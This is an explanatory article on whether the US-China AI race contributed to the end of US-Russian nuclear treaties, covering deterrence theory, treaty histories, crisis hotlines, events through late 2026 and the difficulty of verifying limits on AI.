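# How the US-China AI race affects nuclear arms control, hotlines and crisis communication

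## Nuclear arms control, crisis lines and the AI race in outline

The United States and China are each trying to develop and deploy more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before the other, a contest usually called the AI race. Both have nuclear weapons, as does Russia. For half a century, Washington and Moscow managed their nuclear rivalry partly through arms control, meaning negotiated limits on weapons, and partly through communication links meant to stay open when relations were bad. The last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals lapsed on 5 February 2026, when the AI race was well under way.

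AI might make that situation worse. It could give governments reasons to refuse new limits, corrupt or overload the links between them, or help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces. It might also help, since automation can process information faster and leave leaders more time to decide. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

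### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack by threatening a response that would do more damage than the attack was worth. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but an attacker can try to destroy those weapons in the first strike. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a paper for the American research institute RAND, therefore disputed the assumption of many commentators in the 1950s that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. One old bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, so having as many weapons as the enemy did not guarantee deterrence. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

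Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost, without disastrous accidents or false alarms. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Survival gets most of the attention, but the order to retaliate depends on NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the people, sensors and links through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. A state that loses its NC3 may be unable to retaliate, even if many of its missiles survive.

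Mutual assured destruction results when both sides have a second-strike capability and both know it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that it arguably contributed to the relative peace between nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century.

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) with a numerical example that runs roughly as follows. State A is thinking of attacking State B. B needs about 100 surviving missiles to punish A badly enough to deter it. Each missile that A fires has an even chance of destroying one of B's. If B has 200 missiles, A can fire one at each and expect to leave 100, so A needs slightly more than 200 to leave B with fewer than that. If B has 400, A must destroy three-quarters of them, which takes two shots at each. If B has 800, A must destroy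 seven-eighths, which takes three shots at each. The last column of the table extends Schelling's calculation to an attacker whose missiles succeed three times in four.

| B's missiles | Share A must destroy | Missiles A needs at a 50% success rate | Missiles A needs at a 75% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | one-half | 200 | about 133 |
| 400 | three-quarters | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | seven-eighths | 2,400 | about 1,333 |

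At the 50% rate, *k* shots at each of B's *N* missiles leave *N* × (1/2)^*k* of them, so A needs about *N* × log₂(*N*/100) missiles to reduce B to its minimum of 100. This requirement grows faster than B's force. With 200 missiles each, A can just about disarm B by firing everything, but with 400 each, A has only half of what it needs. Larger equal forces can therefore be safer than smaller ones. Schelling warned that attention to surprise attack might reverse the usual conclusion about disarmament.

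The right-hand column shows the effect of better counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. With 400 missiles each and a 75% success rate, A can now bring B down to its minimum, even though B starts with as many missiles as before. Better guidance or better knowledge of where B's missiles are could produce that change. Horowitz and colleagues see the main obstacle to counterforce as finding mobile missiles and submarines and tracking them long enough for a weapon to arrive. Machine learning could in principle help by sifting large amounts of sensor data, though they caution that a disarming strike would need the results in real time.

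This crude example leaves out submarines that A cannot find and the possibility that B launches on warning, before A's missiles land. Each missile in the example also carries only one warhead. If each carried three, A's 200 missiles would have 600 warheads, and A could aim two at each of B's 200 missiles and keep 200 in reserve.

### Strategic stability and its critics

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons. Fear can undermine it even when a government doesn't want war. If state A's missiles are vulnerable and A believes state B is about to attack, striking first looks better than waiting. B can see this, so it also has a reason to strike early. A reason to think that attacking first is better than waiting is called a first-strike incentive.

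Washington and Moscow adopted much of this thinking as policy. In a joint statement of June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), they pledged to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and reduce the number of warheads on each missile or bomber.

Governments have never wanted only stability, though. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling, whom many regard as the father of strategic stability, was at the same time working out how to use nuclear danger to coerce. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling advised President Kennedy that any nuclear use should aim to influence the Soviet leadership's perception of risk, with the destruction of the target "incidental". Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later recalled the objection that three bombs might bring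 six in reply, then twelve, until somebody decided to launch a full first strike. Gavin also questions whether stability is always desirable.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press argue that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. A government that accepts this advice will see an AI system able to expose an enemy's missiles as an advantage to pursue, and will give little weight to warnings that it is destabilising.

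### What the treaties limited

Four US-Soviet or US-Russian treaties matter most here.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could defend two areas, later one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, and neither could build a nationwide shield. The reasoning follows from Wohlstetter's hurdles, since a shield that stops 100 retaliating missiles has the same effect as a first strike that destroys them on the ground.

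The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. It covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that can reach the other side's homeland. It cut each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

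New START took effect in February 2011. The U.S. State Department's *New START* lists three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons;
- 800 launchers, deployed and non-deployed, with the nuclear-equipped heavy bombers included in the total.

The warhead figure is a little artificial, because each deployed bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The ceiling on launchers stopped either side from keeping a large spare stock and expanding quickly.

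Numerical limits would have meant little without verification, which treaty partners carry out through inspections, data exchanges and satellite observation. Under New START, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring.

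None of the four treaties is still in force. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019; START I expired in 2009 and New START in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls this the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons. But according to the Arms Control Association's chronology, the 1972 limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977 and START I entered into force only in 1994. Washington and Moscow relied on political pledges for part of that interval. In February 2026, Russian officials offered a similar pledge, saying that Russia would keep to New START's central limits as long as the United States did.

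China was not a party to any of the four. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that China declined to join US-Russian talks in 2020. In 2024 the US Defense Department expected China to have perhaps more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. The United States' main rival in the AI race is therefore a country with which it has never had a treaty limiting nuclear forces. Most experience of nuclear arms control is between the United States and Russia, so an argument that holds for one pair of countries may not hold for the other.

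### Three kinds of crisis line

A hotline in the strict sense connects heads of government. Washington and Moscow agreed on the first on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, provided for a telegraph link "for use in time of emergency", with a radio circuit as a backup. The link carried printed messages, not calls on a red telephone, and Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government agreed to deliver the messages it received promptly to its leader.

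A risk-reduction centre is a permanently staffed office that exchanges notifications with its counterpart abroad. These are formatted messages that give advance notice of a missile launch, a movement of forces or some other agreed event. On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up the first pair of centres, which began work on 1 April 1988. President Reagan described them, in remarks kept by the Reagan Library (1987), as the first new direct channel between the capitals since the hotline. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* states that they do not replace the hotline and have no role in managing crises.

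They are ordinarily used for narrower purposes, such as giving notice of missile launches. A 1988 US-Soviet agreement, available from the Federation of American Scientists, requires at least 24 hours' notice of any strategic ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. A test can look like the start of an attack on radar, and an officer who already has those details is less likely to mistake it for one.

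Military-to-military lines connect defence ministries or commanders. They suit incidents that are too small or too fast for heads of government, such as a collision between aircraft or a patrol on the wrong side of a boundary. The earliest well-known example links the directors-general of military operations of India and Pakistan and dates from soon after the two countries' war in December 1971. The United States and China agreed on a Defense Telephone Link in February 2008.

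These lines can fail when a leader declines to answer a hotline, a government stops sending notifications, or an officer picks up the phone without authority to say anything useful. AI could affect each line differently.

### The AI race in late 2026

The AI race has three main strands: frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), the advanced chips that train and run them, and military uses. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, under rules that it keeps changing. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) lists military uses including intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous movement, and points to recent battlefield examples in Ukraine and the Middle East. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights"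 of science and technology. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ranks the United States first and China second. Yet when Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI and to set up the incident channel. Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make intentions clearer without limiting weapons. They include no verification or enforcement, and they leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can.

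### Telling an observed effect from a proposed one

Plausible stories about AI and nuclear war are easy to construct, and many of the events they describe have other explanations. Four questions help separate effects that have happened from those that people have only proposed.

1. Did AI competition come before the change? The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, long before the present contest over frontier models, so that contest cannot have caused the withdrawal.
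2. Did decision-makers name it? A speech, an official letter or a negotiating record in which an official gives AI as a reason is much better evidence than an analyst's inference. It is still imperfect, because officials conceal motives and sometimes offer pretexts.
3. Can the causal steps be traced? Take the claim that AI is driving a state to build more missiles. AI would have to improve a rival's ability to find that state's launchers, or appear to; the state's leaders would have to learn of this and worry about it; and they would have to order more missiles for that reason. A demonstration that software can recognise launchers in satellite images covers only part of the opening step.
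4. Did the same change happen where AI played no part? In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put off considering the SALT II arms treaty. Quarrels over other matters have stopped arms control before, so a similar breakdown today needs more than the presence of AI to count as AI's doing.

The AI race cannot have caused a change that came before it. Silence from officials is weaker evidence against the race's influence, because governments keep nuclear planning secret and the record of the AI race is short. A proposed effect can still matter even if nobody has observed it, especially when the event in question is a nuclear war.

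The same questions apply to hopeful claims. The incident channel meets the timing and naming criteria because officials created it expressly to deal with AI. The claim that such a channel makes war less likely needs separate evidence.

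## Why the nuclear treaties ended, and whether AI played a part

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and require it to say what those events are. Governments have therefore left a fairly full record of why they gave up each treaty. If a government had withdrawn because of AI, that record would probably show some sign of it.

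### Three American withdrawals

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Bush argued that the treaty stopped the country from developing defences against missiles fired by terrorists or "rogue states", and that the Cold War hostility behind it was over. AI played no part in the decision. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, though not a threat to Russian security, but Moscow has continued to complain about American missile defences, including when it explained its suspension of New START.

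The INF Treaty broke down over several years. The US State Department questioned Russia's compliance in 2014, and Washington later identified the weapon at issue as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just short of the banned range. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with armed drones and with missile-defence launchers in Romania. On 1 February 2019, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave in six months unless Russia returned to compliance. The United States left on 2 August.

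China gave Washington a second reason to leave the INF Treaty. The treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned ranges, and Trump complained in October 2018 that the United States was holding back while Russia and China were not. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) traces the INF Treaty's end partly to US-China competition, since Washington wanted more freedom to act in the Indo-Pacific. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had withdrawn from both INF and Open Skies because of Russian violations, and did not cite China as a reason (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026).

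The timing is less clear-cut for the INF Treaty than for the ABM Treaty. China had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI ten days after Pompeo's announcement. But by then the dispute over the missile was about five years old. Russia's complaint about drones was the part of the dispute closest to AI, and it concerned how far they could fly and where they took off, not whether they could choose their own targets.

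The Open Skies Treaty allowed its more than thirty members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia about a year later. The United States complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of using the pictures to pick targets for precision weapons. Some American supporters of withdrawal also thought good satellites made the flights redundant, which was an argument about imaging technology rather than AI.

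### Russia suspends New START, and the treaty runs out

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, almost a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and he also wanted France and Britain included in arms control talks. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) also cites American missile defence, and presents the suspension as an inevitable response to the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy".

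Russia had already halted inspections and now stopped exchanging data and notifications, but it promised to stay within the treaty's limits until February 2026. The United States took matching steps. The limits seem to have mostly held. State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above them, although one judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

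Washington had imposed its chip controls on China four months before Putin's announcement, so this was the first breakdown to fall clearly within the present AI race. But Russia is not the main competitor in that race, and its officials were talking about Ukraine. They also rejected compartmentalisation, the old practice of negotiating about nuclear weapons separately from everything else. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, complained in 2023 that it meant discussing whatever interested the Americans and dropping what mattered to Russia.

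New START allowed only one five-year extension, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021, so it could not be extended past February 2026. The two governments could still have agreed to respect its limits without a treaty, and on 22 September 2025 Putin offered to do that for a year, without inspections. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea.

Washington never replied formally. Liang (2026) describes New START's last days in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which Putin's spokesman confirmed and American officials did not. The treaty lapsed on 5 February, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". According to Zeale's *Rubio says New START expiration ends outdated arms treaty*, he also called New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated". The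 charge of violation applies much more clearly to the suspended inspections and data exchanges than to the treaty's ceilings.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio had given the main American reason the day before, saying that true arms control is now impossible without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). DiNanno made the same case at length in Geneva, calling China's build-up "the crux of the problem" and saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense. New START also left out Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, while covering almost all of the weapons the United States had deployed. And it did not constrain two new Russian systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo.

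Neither DiNanno nor the Russian Foreign Ministry mentioned AI in their statements. DiNanno's omission is more telling because his speech did discuss new technology: a Russian project to put a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, and an alleged Chinese method of hiding nuclear tests from seismic monitors. If he thought AI had made New START obsolete, he could easily have said so there.

### Why China refuses limits

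China had already refused to join nuclear arms control talks before New START ended. It declined in 2020 and again in August 2025, and on 6 February 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated that it would not take part "at this stage". Shen said that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" and should cut their nuclear arsenals first.

RAND puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, more than double what it was five years earlier. The United States and Russia both have far more, counting reserves. A three-way treaty with an equal ceiling at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads would let China add about 950 warheads. A freeze at current numbers would legally lock China into a smaller arsenal. Deep American and Russian cuts would avoid both problems, but Washington doesn't want to make them while China is building. A treaty with unequal limits is possible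 in principle, though it isn't obvious what the United States would offer in return.

Beijing has at times been willing to talk about nuclear weapons without discussing limits on them. Senior American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023. In July 2024 China called off further talks, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and other, unspecified acts against China's core interests. The Federation of American Scientists names increased trade restrictions as a second cause. If those restrictions included the controls on advanced chips, this breakdown has the closest link to the AI race of any described here.

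Taiwan arms sales still seem a much likelier reason than chip controls for China's suspension of the nuclear talks in 2024. Chinese officials came to the talks three weeks after Washington tightened the chip controls in October 2023. They also came despite earlier Taiwan arms sales, so the sequence can't show which grievance weighed more in 2024. But China named Taiwan as its reason, and it had cut contacts over arms sales before, suspending military exchanges with the United States in January 2010, well before any restrictions on AI chips. Taiwan was still a bargaining point in early 2026, when, as Liang notes, Beijing reportedly warned that a new arms package could derail Trump's planned visit.

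### From February to the Shenzhen summit

Trump's "better" treaty made little progress in the months after New START lapsed. By late May the Russian Foreign Ministry described the dialogue with Washington as temporarily closed. On 5 August 2026, six months after New START expired, the Russian daily Kommersant published *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). A source told the paper that Russia and the United States had no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything further.

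Trump tried again in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House said he had argued for three-way arms control negotiations with Russia and China. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) notes that the announcement included no sign that either country had agreed, and no format, timetable or list of weapons.

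Trump and Ryabkov gave conflicting accounts of what happened next. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reports that on 16 October Trump told an interviewer the United States was already negotiating with both countries about denuclearisation. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that four days later Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming the strategic stability dialogue with Washington.

The nuclear powers also had some quieter contacts. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes an unpublicised meeting in New York in the week of 5 October between officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials had also told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were talking to China about its growing arsenal and about an alleged nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal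 visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this. These contacts may be useful, but officials can exchange views for years without negotiating over numbers of weapons.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their agreement, which has four numbered points. The first three concern United Nations reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits or date and did not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace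 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The formula about nuclear war goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would take part in arms control. That omission was perhaps the only new thing at Shenzhen, but it doesn't mean China has given up the demand. Trump told Fox News that same morning that China had responded to a request to stop building by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons.

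Russia has since moved further from the old framework. At a forum in Doha on 5 December, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov doubted that reviving the earlier agreements would be useful. According to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026), he said Russia must take account of France's plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe and cannot ignore the British and French arsenals, because Britain and France are American allies. He expressed respect for China's position and added that Russia has no military alliance with China.

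Washington wants China in any new treaty, Moscow wants Britain and France counted, and Beijing has wanted the United States and Russia to cut their larger arsenals first. These demands are about how many nuclear weapons each country has, and they would make a treaty hard to negotiate even if none of these countries had an AI industry.

### An arms race or an opening

Many arms control advocates saw the expiry as starting a new arms race or intensifying one already under way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The End of New START Doesn’t Have to Mean the End* warned of a race that nobody could win. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, blames Trump for rejecting Putin's offer and not trying to negotiate a successor. His editorial on Shenzhen, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), calls the new dialogue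 "useful but woefully insufficient" and proposes that the five powers freeze the size of their forces while they talk.

The advocates' fear rests partly on how quickly both sides could expand. Many American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold, so either country could load more without building a single missile. The Federation of American Scientists estimates what that could add:

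| Force | Possible addition to deployed warheads |
| --- | --- |
| US land-based missiles | up to about 400 |
| US submarine missiles | about 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 in theory |
| US bombers | up to about 800 |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 |
| Russian submarine missiles | about 200 to 300 |
| Russian bombers | hundreds |

The bombers could be ready within days or weeks, while the American submarines would need many months because each has to come into port in turn. If both sides loaded everything they could, which the Federation thinks is unlikely, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly get ahead if the United States started adding warheads.

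Heather Williams takes the opposite view in *Three Truths About the End of New START*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She defines an arms race as a cycle in which each side builds in direct response to the other, which is not what happened after 2010. China's force of intercontinental missiles grew by 88 per cent and Russia's submarine-launched missiles by over 20 per cent, while the American totals for those types fell by 11 and 17 per cent. Williams wants the United States to diversify and modestly expand its arsenal while seeking a new kind of agreement, beginning with a meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi.

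These figures are good evidence against the claim that the American buildup drove Russia and China to build. They are a weaker measure of who is ahead, because China started with a small force, so even modest additions produce a large percentage increase. They also count only offensive weapons, whereas Russia and China object to American missile defence as well. RAND takes a middle position, arguing that a sudden race is unlikely because Washington and Moscow are more confident in their second-strike capability than they were during the Cold War, but that the loss of regular dialogue makes misjudgement more likely.

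It is not yet clear which reading is right. In August Russia was still keeping to the old ceilings, according to Kommersant's *Россия и США полгода живут без контроля над вооружениями* (2026). Its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, though it had confirmed that it was ready to load reserve warheads and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role. This account, from Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), comes from Russian state media. Gatilov had reason to make Washington look bad, so his concession that it was not yet talking about an increase is more believable. Williams had recommended a summit at which the three leaders would commit to specific measures such as hotlines and keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. The summit has now taken place, but the leaders left both measures out of the declaration.

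### The case for an indirect effect of AI

The table applies the four tests to each decision. Its last column gives a similar, earlier breakdown in which AI competition could not have played a part.

| Decision | AI race under way? | AI named as a reason? | Possible route from AI | Earlier parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US leaves ABM Treaty, 2002 | No | No | None | Not needed |
| US leaves INF Treaty, 2019 | In an early form | No | None that fits a dispute dating from 2014 | US leaves ABM Treaty, 2002 |
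| US leaves Open Skies, 2020 | In an early form | No | None | Russia suspends the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 2007 |
| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | Yes | No | General hostility at most | Carter shelves SALT II over Afghanistan, 1980 |
| China suspends nuclear talks, 2024 | Yes | No | Chip controls sour relations | China suspends military exchanges over Taiwan, 2010 |
| New START expires, 2026 | Yes | No | Fear of AI adds to China's build-up | The 1972 limits on offensive missiles lapse, 1977 |

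AI looks very unlikely to have ended the treaties directly. An indirect effect is more plausible, and the best argument for it is that governments no longer keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes. Russia will not discuss nuclear limits without a general improvement in relations, and China wants the United States to respect its core interests first. If any dispute can hold up nuclear talks, the one over AI chips can too. Leaders in the United States and China treat technological leadership as something only one country can win. A government that thinks this way may see little value in compromising with the same rival over missiles, and it could refuse without mentioning AI. RAND lists technological rivalry, along with mistrust and diverging priorities, among the conditions that make deterrence without arms control more brittle.

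AI has been one of the easier subjects for Washington and Beijing to discuss, which is evidence against the idea that rivalry over AI is weakening the will to compromise. That idea is plausible, and some version of it may well be true of the general mood between them, but it implies that AI itself should be among the hardest subjects. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, four months after China had broken off the arms control talks. The September 2026 visit produced the AI incident channel, but nobody took up Trump's proposal on nuclear arms. At Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, on the same day that the three leaders failed to agree to negotiate about warheads. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) had anticipated this in May, and recommended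 AI as a way to start a strategic conversation that China would not hold about its stockpile.

Talking about AI commits the two countries to little, since none of these agreements limits what either can build. That weakens the comparison, but the nuclear dialogue that China abandoned in 2024 was not going to limit anything either.

AI may have contributed in a second indirect way, by encouraging China's nuclear build-up. Washington let New START lapse largely because of that build-up, and Beijing may be building partly because it fears that AI will help the United States find its missiles. The timing neither supports this nor rules it out. China's three new fields of missile silos became public in 2021, before the chip controls but after militaries had begun using machine learning to search images. DiNanno complains that Beijing still denies the evidence of these sites, so there is little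 official explanation to test. Silos are also an odd response to better searching because they cannot move, although a large number of them gives an attacker more targets to hit.

The end of the treaties may also intensify the AI race. The Federation of American Scientists expects that, without New START's inspections and data, American and Russian planners will assume the worst about each other and spend more on several things, including AI.

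The evidence for an indirect effect would be stronger if Chinese officials refused a round of nuclear talks and cited chip controls as the reason, or offered to discuss warheads if Washington relaxed the controls. Either would show that the two disputes had become part of the same negotiation.

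## How AI competition could make new nuclear limits harder to agree

AI could obstruct a new nuclear treaty, although it did not end the old ones. Arms control has worked best on large objects that stay in one place long enough for the other side to count them. AI software doesn't fit that description, and it may also change how much a government can safely reveal to a rival.

### What a treaty can count

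Missile silos are easy to count because their size makes them hard to hide. A silo for the American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres across, and digging one produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, as Morić and Korda (2025) point out in *Inspections without Inspectors*. In 2021, private analysts used satellite pictures to reveal hundreds of new silos in northern China in about two months.

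A trained AI model is a file, so a government that has one copy can easily make many more. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* describes how an update can improve a weapon without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Much of the technology is also civilian. Software that identifies lorries in satellite images could identify missile launchers if it were trained on different data.

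*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with a study of twenty-four military technologies. It compares how easily an outsider can tell the military version of each technology from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and they learn more beyond what they came to check when the technology is widely used.

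| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would need to examine an AI system's inner workings to learn what it was for, and governments would refuse because an inspection might expose other weapons or commercial secrets.

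Inspectors have faced a similar problem before. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. They see no equivalent for AI, because methods for working out what happens inside a neural network do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

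Even a nuclear treaty that doesn't limit AI could become harder to agree if AI improves weapons that the treaty leaves out. New START did not cover conventional cruise missiles, submarine-hunting drones or missile interceptors. If AI made these much better at destroying nuclear forces, the balance could shift while both sides obeyed every limit in the treaty. A worried government might refuse to limit its warheads unless the treaty also covered those weapons, and negotiators would then need some way to limit software.

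AI competition may be less of a barrier to new nuclear limits than it looks. Washington and Moscow signed SALT I and START I while both were making their missiles more accurate, which neither treaty restricted. Negotiators can also limit the equipment that uses AI software, much as the ABM Treaty limited interceptors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour where capabilities are impossible to check, though a state would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

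### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

Even missiles are hard to limit when satellites alone can't verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an agreement needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state's forces to attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns its layout.

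In the model, State A monitors State B, which could arm in secret. Agreement is possible only if A's access falls between a minimum and a maximum. Below the minimum, B would find cheating worthwhile. Above the maximum, A would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of access allows an agreement.

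Some invented numbers show where the minimum comes from. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs B 1 unit, has one chance in ten of succeeding, and brings a gain of 40 if it does. On average the attempt is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. B loses the rewards of the deal, worth 10, if A catches the attempt, and also if it succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. So B will comply if cheating carries at least a 30 per cent chance of losing the deal. Success accounts for 10 points of that. Monitoring has to supply the other 20 by catching two-ninths, or about 22 per cent, of the attempts that fail. Leaving aside the model's discount on future gains, the general formula is:

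minimum chance of detection = ((*pg* − *c*)/*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *g* the gain, *c* the cost and *s* the value of the deal's rewards. If the gain rises from 40 to 60, the minimum doubles to about 44 per cent.

The maximum access a deal can give inspectors depends on what each side could gain by breaking it. A, the inspecting side, could exploit what it has learned, while B could shut the inspectors out and then arm. The deal has to offer enough to outweigh both temptations, and A's temptation grows with more access while B's grows with the gain from arming. A technology that makes secret arming more rewarding therefore narrows the range of access that would work, by lowering the maximum and raising the minimum.

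If A's own satellites and spies already provide the minimum information it needs, B need not grant any access, and the maximum B could safely allow stops mattering. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded a few years later, after satellite surveillance had improved. Iraq in the 1990s is their example of a case where no level of access could satisfy both sides. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him.

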